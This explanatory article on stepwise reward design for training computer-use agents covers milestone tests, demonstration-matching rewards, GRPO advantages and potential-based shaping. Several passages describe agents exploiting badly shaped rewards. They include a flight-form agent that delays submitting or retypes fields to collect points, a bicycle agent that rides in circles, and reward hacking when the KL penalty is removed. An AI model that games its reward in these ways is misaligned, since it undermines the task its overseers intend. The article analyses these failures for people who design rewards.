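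The designer must also give each checkpoint a point value. Xu and colleagues had someone who hadn't worked on the tasks review all the values for consistency. Half of their overall score comes from the share of points earned and half from full completion, so an agent with nine points out of ten scores 0.45 and one with all ten scores 1. This keeps the score for partial progress well below the score for success, as the large final reward does in the expense example.

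Testing the checks takes a considerable part of the work. For AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, six volunteers with programming skills found more than 30 bugs. OSWorld had two people other than the writer attempt each task, went through four rounds of corrections, and still expected some wrong verdicts to remain.

The hours for OSWorld and TheAgentCompany date from 2024, and coding models could now write many of the scripts faster. But people still do much of this work. For *AgencyBench* (2026), 20 experts wrote the requirements, scoring criteria and evaluation scripts for 138 tasks, and a panel of four had to approve each task unanimously. Generating the environment together with its answers can avoid part of the work. In *AutoBuddy* (2026), for example, code computes the correct outcomes from a simulated company's records.

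None of the sources cited here timed the design of a stepwise reward for a computer task. The 11 tests in the expense example would surely take less than 22 hours to write, the total at OSWorld's two hours per evaluation. Six of them read a value from a form and two read the title of a screen, so a designer could write one function for each kind and reuse it. The 22 hours don't include the work of choosing how much reward each milestone should earn.

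### Why weights cost more than tests

The clearest comparison of the two kinds of work comes from simulated robots. The ManiSkill robot benchmark includes a full dense reward, written by hand, for the task of opening a cabinet door. This reward scores the robot continuously on quantities such as the distance between its hand and the door handle, the angle of its grip, and the speed of the door. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) replaces it with stage indicators, which are true-or-false tests of how far the robot has got in the task.

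| | Full dense reward | Stage indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | more than 100 | 7 |
| Numbers to tune | more than 20 | 1 |
| What the designer writes | About ten scoring terms with their scales and limits | Two tests: has the robot grasped the handle, and is the door open far enough? |

According to Mu and colleagues, ManiSkill's dense reward for this family of tasks took over a month to develop. Most of that effort goes into choosing the terms and tuning their numbers. A designer can test a true-or-false check in seconds by putting the robot or app into the right state and running the function, but has to train an agent to find out whether a weight is right. If each of 20 numbers had three plausible values, there would be about 3.5 billion combinations, so designers change a few numbers at a time, train again and look at the result.

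The numbers also depend on each other. While the door is opening, the ManiSkill reward adds up to 1.5 for the door's speed. Once the door is open far enough, the robot should hold it still, so the reward drops this speed term. Without a correction, the total reward could then fall by 1.5, and the robot might learn to keep the door slightly less open than required. The code therefore adds a constant 1.5 once the door is open far enough. If the designer increases the maximum value of the speed term, the constant has to increase with it.

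The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the seven lines. They call an existing function to detect a grasp, and the benchmark's own success test supplies a third stage indicator. They also do less than the hand-written reward. Robots that Mu and colleagues trained on the stage indicators alone had limited success. Their full method also trains a neural network for each stage to recognize states that lead to the next one, and uses its output to reward progress between stages. With this addition, the reward did about as well as the hand-written one in two families of tasks, moving objects and turning faucets. They don't report the same for cabinet doors, the example in the code comparison.

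A milestone reward for software resembles the stage indicators more than the full dense reward because it consists of true-or-false tests. There is rarely an obvious distance between two screens to scale, so tuning should take less time than it does for robots, although the expense task still has 11 amounts to set. Reading the evidence probably takes more time than it does for robots, because a robot simulator provides the exact angle of the door, while an app may keep the equivalent fact in an undocumented database.

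### Trial and error among experts

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how people choose the numbers in a reward. In their survey of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. The researchers then watched 30 people with experience in the field, mostly graduate students, design a reward in one-hour sessions.

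The task uses a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps, and its goal is to be hungry for as few of them as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward is only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants also chose the learning algorithm and its settings. They could have used the true goal as the reward, with 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and any of the available algorithms could have learned from it.

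Almost all of them (97%) added extra rewards or penalties anyway. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 53% submitted an invalid one, meaning that in at least some layouts of the grid, the best policy under that reward was not the best policy for the task. 83% of the rewards were valid when the food and water were on adjacent corners, but only 47% were valid when they were on opposite corners.

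Booth and colleagues trace most of these mistakes to a habit that 83% of participants showed: rating how good each situation was in itself, without considering how the rewards would add up over an episode. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at almost every step. A designer assigning rewards to milestones on a screen could easily fall into the same habit, because each amount can look reasonable by itself.

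The study also found that people fitted their rewards to one learning algorithm. The researchers retrained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms with fixed settings. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had rejected a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. "Better" meant an average of four more steps without hunger per episode, which is a fairly low threshold.

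Separate experiments without participants support the finding more strongly. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards using Q-learning, and on 107 of the participants' rewards using four algorithms. They then compared how the rewards ranked under different setups. A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. The correlations were 0.04 to 0.12 when the discount factor or learning rate changed, and −0.08 to 0.25 when the algorithm changed. The highest was between PPO and A2C, which are closely related. With one reward, agents went about 28 steps per episode without hunger when trained with DDQN, and about 3 when trained with A2C.

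The experiment used a single grid world and no language models, so its numbers don't carry over to computer tasks. But there is reason to expect the same problem there, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of attempts and PPO doesn't. A designer who has carefully tuned the reward amounts for PPO may have to tune them again for GRPO, even if every test of the interface still works.

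## What do expert demonstrations contribute?

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of actions that completes a task. It can spare a designer some of the work described so far, because it shows at least one route that succeeds. Suppose a person records the 13-step expense task described earlier. The recording can supply four parts of a reward:

| Part of the reward | What the recording supplies | What it leaves open |
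|---|---|---|
| Step limits and length penalties | The task took 13 actions | Whether a shorter route exists |
| Milestones | The screens and saved records along the way | Which of them are necessary |
| Completion criterion | The app's data before and after the task | Which of the changes matter |
| Target actions | The click or text at each step | Which other actions would work as well |

The recording's step count is usually safe to use as a limit. A designer can end an attempt after, say, 26 actions, or subtract a little from the reward for each action past the thirteenth. A detour in the recording only makes the limit a little loose. Penalizing an agent for stopping too soon is riskier. An agent that uses the app's quick-add box could finish the task in about nine actions, and a rule against stopping before the thirteenth would penalize that correct result.

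Choosing milestones takes more judgment because the recording also includes states that don't matter, such as a menu the person opened by mistake. With several recordings, the designer can keep only the states they share, and some newer methods use a model to select them. To define the completion criterion, the designer can compare the app's database before and after the task. The new record contains the title, amount and payer, but also a timestamp and an ID number that will differ next time, so the designer still has to decide which fields to test.

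Target actions require the least work from the designer, because a program compares each of the agent's actions with the recorded one and the designer doesn't have to read the interface tree or a database. But target actions tie the reward most closely to a single route through the task.

### A reward built from 135 scripts

Dong, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General Computer Control with Hierarchical Agents and Multi-Level Action Spaces*, use demonstrations in all four ways. They trained ComputerAgent, a network with only 15 million parameters, on 135 desktop tasks such as copying and pasting, web browsing and changing system settings. For each task they wrote a script of what they call the one optimal sequence of actions. A pointer marks the agent's place in the script, and if the agent stops before the pointer reaches the end, that counts as stopping early.

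ComputerAgent chooses each action in two stages. A manager picks the kind of action: a single key, a key combination, a mouse action, or a meta-action such as waiting or stopping. A sub-policy then picks the specific action, for example one of 78 key combinations. For the mouse, it picks one of nine regions of the screen, one of nine subregions within that region, and one of eight interactions, such as pressing the left button.

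The reward adds a score for each stage and subtracts the penalties:

rₜ = R_manager + 1.2 · R_sub − P

The manager earns 2 points if the kind of action matches the script, plus a streak bonus for consecutive correct choices. The sub-policy earns 6 points for the right key or key combination. For a mouse action, it earns 3 points for the right interaction and up to 3 more for the position:

position bonus = 3 · max(0, 1 − d/d₀)

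Here d is the distance between the chosen position and the scripted one, and d₀ is the distance at which the bonus reaches zero. If the agent presses the correct button at a distance of d₀/2 from the scripted position, the sub-policy earns 3 + 1.5, or 4.5 of the possible 6 points.

P is the sum of five penalties. The paper states several of the amounts more than once, and the versions don't always agree:

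| Term | When it applies | Table of settings | Elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's streak bonus | Consecutive correct choices | 2 | 5 |
| Sub-policy's streak bonus | Consecutive correct choices | 2 | 1 |
| Repetition penalty | Third identical action in a row, and each one after it | 3, 9, 21, … | In the main text, a fixed cost from the second one on |
| Stalled-progress penalty | Pointer hasn't moved for more than three steps | 4 | 2 |
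| Step penalty | Every step | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Early-stop penalty | Agent stops before the end of the script | 2 | 2 |
| Exploration penalty | Every step, growing by 10% for each step past the expected length | 0.2 at first | In the main text, depends on the mouse's distance from its target |

The table of settings has 17 entries for the environment. Sixteen determine the reward, and the other apparently ends an episode when its total reward falls to −200. The formulas also depend on two numbers missing from the table, d₀ and a factor that scales the streak bonus. Target actions save the designer from writing tests, but this reward has almost as many numbers to tune as the hand-written robot reward in ManiSkill.

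### Scoring one episode

An invented script for copying a document's text has four steps: press the left mouse button in the document, release it, press Ctrl+A, and press Ctrl+C. An agent follows the script but presses Ctrl+B by mistake before Ctrl+A. The scores below use the amounts in the table of settings. They assume the manager's streak bonus is a flat 2 points from the second correct choice onwards, and they leave out the sub-policy's streak bonus, which doesn't appear in any of the paper's formulas.

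| Agent's action | Scripted action | Manager | Sub-policy × 1.2 | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press mouse button | Press mouse button | 2 | 7.2 | −0.70 | 8.50 |
| Release mouse button | Release mouse button | 4 | 7.2 | −0.70 | 10.50 |
| Ctrl+B | Ctrl+A | 4 | 0 | −0.70 | 3.30 |
| Ctrl+A | Ctrl+A | 4 | 7.2 | −0.70 | 10.50 |
| Ctrl+C | Ctrl+C | 4 | 7.2 | −0.72 | 10.48 |

The agent earns 43.28 points before discounting, compared with 40 without the mistake. The wrong shortcut raises the total because it is still a key combination, so the manager receives 4 points for choosing the right kind of action, while the step subtracts only 0.7. Including the sub-policy's streak bonus at a flat 2 points narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it.

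The stalled-progress penalty is meant to stop an agent from lingering like this. It works with the table's amounts, since the agent loses about 0.7 points on its fourth wrong shortcut in a row. With the smaller penalties in the paper's appendix, the agent still earns about 1.7 points for the same shortcut. Reproducing the reward therefore requires knowing which version the code used.

The repetition penalty has the opposite fault because, as written, it makes no exception for repetitions that the script requires. If a script calls for five presses of the Tab key, the fifth press incurs a 21-point penalty and earns about 11 points.

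Experiments support one part of this design, the streak bonus. When Dong and colleagues removed it, the F1 score of their best agent, which used DQN (Q-learning with a neural network), fell from 81.3% to 72.5%. F1 combines precision, the share of the agent's actions that match the script, with recall, the share of the script that the agent carries out. Most of DQN's gain from the bonus was in recall, which rose from 71% to 82%. The bonus also added 4.8 points of F1 for PPO and 3.5 for A2C. The experiments don't compare the full reward with an outcome reward, so they can't show how much the other terms contribute.

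### What the success figures measure

The paper's abstract reports 92.1% success on simple tasks, which take fewer than eight actions, and 58.8% on hard ones. In the detailed results, 92.1% is the best agent's normalized reward (its reward on a scale from 0 to 1) on simple tasks. The same agent's normalized reward on hard tasks was 60.8%. The 72.2% given for hard tasks in the introduction is an F1 score. None of the tables reports the share of tasks the agent completed.

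An agent can get most scripted actions right and still rarely get every action in a task right. The agent's recall on hard tasks was 72.9%. If it got each of eight scripted actions right with that probability, independently of the others, it would get all eight right only 8% of the time. The true rate could be much higher, because errors may be concentrated in a few tasks, but neither F1 nor the normalized reward measures it. The reward is especially doubtful here because a wrong shortcut can increase it.

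ComputerAgent also got no useful information from the screen. Dong and colleagues describe its vision module as a dummy to be replaced later. The agent's other inputs included a task identifier and the number of steps taken so far. With one fixed script per task, these two inputs would be enough to memorize every script.

The paper compares ComputerAgent with two general models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which had F1 scores of 58.0% and 60.8%. The comparison favors ComputerAgent, which trained for 100,000 episodes on the same 135 tasks, or about 740 per task, while the GPT models got three examples. If a GPT model copied text through the Edit menu where the script uses Ctrl+C, its actions would count as errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown how well the agent handles new tasks.

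### Rewards for matching a recorded action

Designers now use target actions on a much larger scale, to train language models on public collections of recorded phone and web sessions. The model receives one recorded screenshot, the instruction and the earlier actions, then proposes several possible next actions. The training program scores each proposal against the recorded action. It never runs the proposed actions, so training doesn't require emulators, loading time or tests of an app's state. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) calls this single-turn reinforcement learning because the model supplies only one step and the history always comes from the recording.

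Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, use a typical version. The accuracy score is the product of three tests:

accuracy = (action type matches) × (text matches) × (click is inside the target box)

Each factor is 1 or 0, and a test that doesn't apply to an action has no effect. The total reward is 0.9 times the accuracy plus 0.1 for correctly formatted output. The agent passes the text test if the word-level F1 between its text and the recorded text is above 0.5. If the recording has "pay Ana 60 dollars" and the agent types "pay Ana 600 dollars," three of the four words match, F1 is 0.75, and the agent gets the full reward. An agent that types "60.00" where the recording has "60" gets nothing for accuracy if the code splits the text only at spaces.

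*HiconAgent* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds the scores instead of multiplying them. A response earns 1 point for its format, 1 for the right action type, and up to 1 for the right value. The threshold for text is the same, but a click scores 1 − d, where d is its distance from the recorded point. A click near that point therefore gets most of the credit, whether it lands on the right button or the one next to it.

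Adding the scores can also reward an action that is only partly right. *BTL-UI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that separate rewards for an action's type and its details lead to reward hacking, and it rewards the action only when both are right. ComputerAgent's manager reward separates the two, and gives credit for any key combination where the script calls for a particular one.

Some developers use a model to score the parts that rules handle badly. The *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) describes a language model that scores typed text between 0 and 1. In the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), rules check the format and the action first, and a model judges the reasoning only in responses that pass.

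### When the agent takes another correct route

The order of the fields in the expense form doesn't matter, but the person in the recording starts with the title. Now suppose the model proposes eight actions for this screen: two clicks on the title field, four on the amount field and two on Cancel. Under the reward in *GUI-Libra*, correctly formatted clicks on the title score 1 and all the others score 0.1. GRPO then computes these advantages:

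| Proposed action | Number of proposals | Is it correct? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click the title field | 2 | Yes | 1.0 | +1.73 |
| Click the amount field | 4 | Yes | 0.1 | −0.58 |
| Click Cancel | 2 | No | 0.1 | −0.58 |

Training discourages a click on the amount field exactly as much as a click on Cancel. The smoother distance score in *HiconAgent* doesn't solve this. If the amount field and Cancel are both a tenth of the screen's width from the title field, with d measured in screen widths, the scores are 3, 2.9 and 2.9. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are the same as before. Distance scoring can even reinforce a click on Cancel. If some of the proposals are scrolls, which get only the format point, the click on Cancel may score above the group's average, which makes training increase its probability.

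Yang and colleagues call this kind of reward *partially verifiable*. A match shows that an action is correct, assuming the recording is right, but a mismatch doesn't show that it is wrong. They prove a lower bound on the agent's chance J of completing a task:

J ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − η)

H is the maximum number of steps. M is the agent's average chance of choosing the recorded action on recorded screens, and η is its chance of choosing a different action that is also correct. C measures how far the distribution of screens the agent reaches on its own differs from that of the recorded screens, and is 1 if the two distributions are the same.

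For a 10-step task with C = 1, M = 0.90 and η = 0.08, the bound guarantees that the agent succeeds at least 80% of the time. If η is 0, the guaranteed success rate falls to 0%. Both agents have a matching score of 90%, and recordings with one action per screen can't be used to measure η. The bound also assumes that the agent never reaches a screen missing from the recordings, which is unlikely in real software.

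Yang and colleagues propose two changes to the training. The first is a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from a reference model, in this case one already trained on the demonstrations. The penalty limits how far the agent drifts from familiar screens and how much probability it shifts away from the recorded actions. Many similar training methods leave it out.

Yang and colleagues tested the penalty on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The training reward rose about equally with and without it, but without it the models got worse on both held-out recorded steps and AndroidWorld's live tasks. They treat this as a form of reward hacking. Across saved versions of the models, the correlation between scores on the two tests was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it. The strength of the penalty also matters. In AndroidWorld, a 3-billion-parameter model completed 21.7% of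 tasks with no penalty, 25.2% with a coefficient of 0.001, and 20.0% with 0.05.

The second change reduces the negative advantages when few of the proposals match the recording. Yang and colleagues multiply each negative advantage by:

λ = min(λ₀ + κp, 1)

Here p is the share of proposals that match, and λ₀ and κ are constants the designer chooses. The group above has p = 0.25. If both constants are 0.5, for example, λ is 0.625 and the advantage of −0.58 becomes −0.36. The idea is that when most proposals match, the rest are more likely to be real mistakes and should keep their full penalty.

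This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate in AndroidWorld from 39.1% to 42.6%, or about four more tasks, and its success rate on a set of web tasks from 22.2% to 24.4%. These gains are small, and Yang and colleagues say the method is sensitive to its constants. The method also reduces the penalties for clicking Cancel and clicking the amount field by the same proportion. The program can't learn from either change that the amount field was a good choice. For that, it would need more recordings, a judge, or a running copy of the app.

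Errors in the recordings cause similar problems. Yang and colleagues found that about 20% of the action types and coordinates were wrong in AndroidControl, a widely used collection of phone recordings. A reward based on such a step penalizes the correct action and reinforces the mistake. To filter their training data, they had a model predict each recorded action ten times and discarded steps where less than 30% of the predictions matched the recording. They also used a model to check that each recorded click fell on the intended element. About half of the 170,000 steps remained. The first filter probably removes some correct but unusual actions along with the errors.

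Recordings also go out of date. Hu and colleagues point out in their survey that a fixed set of demonstrations captures particular versions of an interface, while interfaces keep changing. If an update moves a button, the recorded click still matches the recorded screenshot, so the problem can't be detected from the training data alone.

Despite these faults, training an agent to match recorded actions can improve it considerably. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the 3-billion-parameter model initially completed 3.5% of AndroidWorld tasks, and 13.0% after learning to imitate demonstrations. Reinforcement learning on about 40,000 recorded steps then raised this to 25.2%, without the agent operating a phone during training. Zhou and colleagues tested their agent only on recorded steps, where it matched 50% to 52% of the actions in three collections. Like the reward, this test counts a correct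 alternative action as an error.

### Using demonstrations to narrow the search

An older method, from *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018), uses demonstrations only to limit what the agent tries while it searches for its first successes. The reward depends only on the outcome, with +1 for success and −1 for failure.

The method turns each demonstration into a set of workflows, which are sequences of loosely described steps. For forwarding an email, a workflow might be to click an email title, click a Forward button, type an address into a text box, and click Send, without specifying which email or address. A small language of constraints expresses these steps. For example, `Click(Tag("img"))` allows a click on any image, and `Click(Near(Text("Bob")))` allows a click on anything close to the word "Bob."

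A program first lists every constraint that fits each demonstrated action. Some are too narrow to help with a new email, and some are so broad that they exclude almost nothing. A simple exploration policy then learns which to use:

1. It picks a demonstration whose goal has the same fields as the current one, such as a sender and a recipient.
2. At each step it samples a constraint, then chooses at random among the actions that the constraint allows.
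3. If the attempt succeeds, the constraints it used become more likely, and the program stores the attempt.
4. A separate neural network learns from the stored successes and from its own attempts.

A workflow that leaves three plausible actions per step instead of 20 cuts the average number of random attempts needed to complete the six-step email task from 64 million (20⁶) to 729 (3⁶). Finding the right workflow takes additional attempts, but the exploration policy has little to learn because its choices depend only on the demonstration and the step number, not on what is on the screen.

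The exploration policy is a poor agent by itself. On a set of email tasks, it succeeded 3% of the time, while the neural network that learned from its successes reached 99%. The exploration policy only has to succeed occasionally, because the neural network takes the page as input and can learn when each action is appropriate.

Liu and colleagues compared workflow-guided exploration with behavioral cloning, in which the agent first learns to copy demonstrations and then continues with reinforcement learning. Both agents used the same neural network. On several of the hardest tasks, workflow-guided exploration with 10 demonstrations earned a higher reward than behavioral cloning with 1,000. On a task that required ticking 5 to 12 checkboxes, with 10 demonstrations for each method, workflow-guided exploration succeeded 84% of the time and behavioral cloning 0%.

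The agents that had copied demonstrations often pressed Submit before they had ticked every box. Liu and colleagues suggest this was because Submit appears in every demonstration, while the boxes vary. ComputerAgent's early-stop penalty addresses the same kind of error by changing the reward. Workflow-guided exploration doesn't change the reward. It lowers the risk of overfitting to a few demonstrations by training the neural network only on its own attempts and those of the exploration policy, never directly on the demonstrations.

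Liu and colleagues also tested their method on a copy of Alaska Airlines' flight search form, where a random agent would have less than a 10⁻²⁰ chance of earning any positive reward. Only this task gave partial credit, based on the share of correct fields in the submitted form. With one demonstration, the agent averaged 0.97 out of 1. The best earlier result, from *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017), was 0.57 with about 80 demonstrations recorded by crowdworkers. The earlier system relied mainly on pixels, while Liu and colleagues' network read the page's interface tree, so the demonstrations account for only part of the difference.

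Mistakes in a demonstration matter less here than they would with a reward for matching the demonstrated actions. The set of workflows includes shortcuts that skip steps, in case the person clicked something by accident. A poor demonstration can slow the search, but it can't make a wrong result count as success. If the neural network finds a better route, it still gets the full reward.

The method needs software that the agent can run many times and a reliable test of the final result. Someone also has to write the constraint language, which limits what the workflows can express. Liu and colleagues' version couldn't describe a click on a synonym of a given word, for example. Narrowing the search wasn't always enough. The success rate was 0% on a task that required acting on every matching post in a social media feed, which takes up to 12 steps.

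The experiments predate agents built on large language models, which already avoid most of the pointless clicks that workflows exclude. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026) describes several recent methods that still use the underlying idea, mixing expert trajectories into a language model's own attempts when rewards are sparse. One of them, Guide, gives the model hints during training and adjusts the updates so that the finished model works without the hints.

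## How can a stepwise reward mislead the agent, and which forms avoid it?

A stepwise reward can teach the wrong behavior even if every test of the interface works. The agent maximizes its total reward over an episode, so rewards that look reasonable for single steps can together favor behavior the designer never intended.

Suppose an agent has to book a flight by filling in an origin, a destination and a date. Entering or erasing a field takes one action. Pressing Submit ends the episode and earns 10 points if all three fields are correct. If the agent never presses Submit, the episode ends after 30 actions. The designer could also reward progress in one of three ways. The agent could get 1 point per correct field after every action before Submit, get 1 point each time it enters a correct value, or gain 1 point when a field becomes correct and lose 1 when it stops being correct.

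| What the agent does | Pay per correct field after every action | Pay per correct entry | Pay for change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills in the form and submits it at action 4 | 16 | 13 | 13 |
| Fills in the form, waits, submits at action 30 | 94 | 13 | 13 |
| Fills in the form, retypes the date 13 times, submits at action 30 | 81 | 26 | 13 |
| Fills in the form, waits, never submits | 87 | 3 | 3 |
| Fills in the form, retypes the date 13 times, never submits | 74 | 16 | 3 |

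Giving the agent points for correct fields after every action encourages it to delay submitting the form. An agent that completes the form but never submits it earns 87 points, compared with 16 for booking the flight promptly. Discounting doesn't solve the problem. With γ at 0.9 and no step limit, collecting 3 points per action forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30 points, while submitting the finished form earns 10.

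If the agent earns a point for each correct entry, it gains nothing by waiting, but it can gain by retyping. Erasing the date and entering it again takes two actions and earns another point. After 13 repetitions the agent has 16 points without submitting anything, more than the 13 it would get for booking promptly.

Rewarding the change in progress at each step removes both incentives, because erasing an entry loses as many points as the next entry gains. All three ways of submitting a correct form earn 13 points, and a small penalty per action or a discount factor below 1 then favors the shortest.

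Klassen (2016) quotes a real case of such a loop in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on reward shaping. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, the agent loses 1 point for every move, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and earns 3 extra for each move in the right direction. One move forward and one move back together earn 2 − 1, or 1 point, so with enough circles the agent earns more than it would by reaching the goal. If it also loses 3 points for each move in the wrong direction, the pair loses 2 points, the same as without the added reward.

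### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule, the potential-based shaping mentioned earlier. If Φ is the potential of a state, a move from state s to state s′ earns this extra reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem guarantees that the best policy with this extra reward is also the best policy without it, and the reverse. To see why, add up the extra rewards over three steps, discounting each as usual:

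(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After N steps, only two terms remain:

total extra reward = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the task continues forever and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. The second term is the potential of the starting state, which the agent's actions don't affect. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount from a given start, so their ranking doesn't change.

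A loop can't raise the total either. As Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, individual steps of a loop can still earn positive rewards, but negative rewards elsewhere cancel them out.

Ng and colleagues also proved that adding any other kind of reward for moving between states may change the best policy, unless more is known about the task.

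The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning, because it holds for any potential, even one that is higher for an empty form than for a completed one. Such a potential leaves the best policy unchanged but steers the agent away from it during training. Bahrpeyma explains that for basic Q-learning, this kind of shaping is equivalent to starting the agent's value estimates at Φ instead of zero, provided the agent chooses between actions only by comparing their values. The potential is then an initial guess that training can correct, and it helps more when the guess is better.

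The ideal guess is the expected return under the best policy, which the designer doesn't know, so the practical choice is a rough estimate. Klassen describes one from the 1999 experiments that resembles a milestone reward. An agent in a grid world has to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential is

Φ = −t · (5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of sub-goals reached and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. The estimate treats all five stages as equally long and assumes the agent is halfway through its current one. Even potentials this rough substantially shortened training in the paper's experiments.

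Potential-based shaping has shown weaker results in larger problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in learning speed, although the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to their scale. A footnote in *AppBuddy* reports that potential-based shaping did worse than one-time rewards on phone tasks.

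### Why the potential must end at zero

Because computer tasks end, the term γᴺΦ(s_N), the discounted potential of the final state, doesn't vanish. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows how this can mislead an agent that starts from a state with a potential of 0 and chooses between two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ at 0.9, the agent gets 900 for choosing the first state and 109 for choosing the second, even though only the second has any real reward. The first state gives the higher total for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

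The potential has to be zero wherever an episode ends. Giving no shaping reward on the final move, as Grześ had earlier suggested, isn't enough, because the designer could have put the same misleading difference one step earlier. The potential must also be zero when an episode stops at a step limit, since the agent's actions determine where it is when time runs out. A screen where one episode ends can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

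In the flight form, let the potential be the number of correct fields and γ be 0.9. Filling in the three fields earns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 points. Pressing Submit moves the agent to a final state with a potential of zero, so it loses 3 points in addition to receiving its outcome reward. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 0.7 − 0.729 × 3 = 0

The agent receives the extra reward as it makes progress and gives it back at the end. Waiting on the completed form changes its score by 0.9 × 3 − 3, or −0.3 points per action. Without this deduction, the agent could gain by delaying the point at which it gives the reward back.

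*Event2Reward* (2026), a system for training robots, follows the theorem in this respect. It adds the discounted difference between successive predictions of progress to the reward and sets the potential of final states to zero.

### What the guarantee costs

Setting the final potential to zero has a serious drawback when no attempt succeeds. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if only the goal earns a reward, all attempts that miss it then have the same return. The paper's method therefore keeps the final potential, even though this may change the best policy.

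The problem is worse with GRPO because the basic algorithm scores each attempt by its total reward. Suppose four attempts at the flight form run out of time with 0, 1, 2 and 3 correct fields. Without discounting and with the final potential set to zero, the last step of each attempt subtracts all the reward it has accumulated. All four totals are therefore 0, and so are the advantages. Keeping the final potential makes the totals 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the advantages about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34.

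The same is true of groups that contain successes. All attempts in a group start from the same state, so exact shaping changes every total by the same constant, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean. Under basic GRPO, shaping that keeps the theorem's guarantee therefore has no effect on training.

PPO is different because its critic allows it to evaluate steps individually. It can reinforce a correct entry before a later deduction cancels its reward, so exact shaping can still influence what the agent tries.

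### The agent that pressed Submit at once

Gur, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Navigate the Web*, tested a potential-based reward on a flight-booking form. Their agent, QWeb, was a small network that read the page's interface tree and was trained with Q-learning. The form had three fields, more than 700 possible airports and over 14 million possible instructions. The agent received +1 for a successful episode, −1 for a failed one, and a penalty of 0.1 for each action to encourage short solutions.

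For the potential, they used the share of elements on the page that matched the finished page:

Φ(s) = matching elements / elements in the goal page

The potential counted three elements in the flight task, so a correct date raised it by 1/3. Opening the date picker without choosing a date left it unchanged. The potential needs no list of milestones, but needs a correct copy of the finished page for every instruction. This copy is easy to produce for a generated practice form but usually impossible for a live website.

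Without the dense reward, QWeb learned to press Submit as its first action, because an untrained agent loses less that way. If the 0.1 step penalty applies to every action, submitting an empty form earns −1.1, while filling in three fields and then submitting earns +0.6 if they are all correct and −1.4 if they aren't. Filling in the fields is better on average only if the agent succeeds more than 15% of the time, and an untrained agent with hundreds of airports to choose from succeeds far less often.

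Here a per-step signal misled an agent on a computer task, but unlike in the bicycle example, the best policy under Gur and colleagues' reward was still to complete the form correctly. The agent got stuck on a bad policy because everything else it could do at the time was worse. The shaping theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but that doesn't rule out this kind of failure. Removing the penalty per action, or giving 0 instead of −1 for failure, didn't solve the problem, because the agent then learned either to submit at once or to act at random until it reached the step limit.

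With the dense reward, and ignoring discounting, an agent that enters one field correctly and then submits gets −1 − 0.2 + 0.33, or about −0.87. With two correct fields it gets about −0.63. Each correct field now earns more than the penalty for entering it, even if the attempt fails.

Besides the dense reward, QWeb needed what Gur and colleagues call shallow encoding, which gives the network direct measures of the overlap between words in the instruction and words on the page. QWeb never completed the form with only one of these additions, but succeeded 100% of the time with both. The pattern was the same on a 12-step social media task, where workflow-guided exploration had scored 0%. QWeb solved the task with both additions, but without the dense reward it usually learned to end the episode as early as possible.

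Gur and colleagues also tried a curriculum, which starts with easy versions of the task and makes them harder. It required an oracle, a program that already had the correct action for each element and so could solve the task itself. In one version, the oracle filled in each field with a probability that started at 0.85 and fell to zero during training, and the agent had to complete the rest. In the other, the oracle chose a subset of the fields as a smaller goal, starting with one field and adding more over time. Combined with shallow encoding, both versions reached over 90% on the flight form, somewhat below the dense reward.

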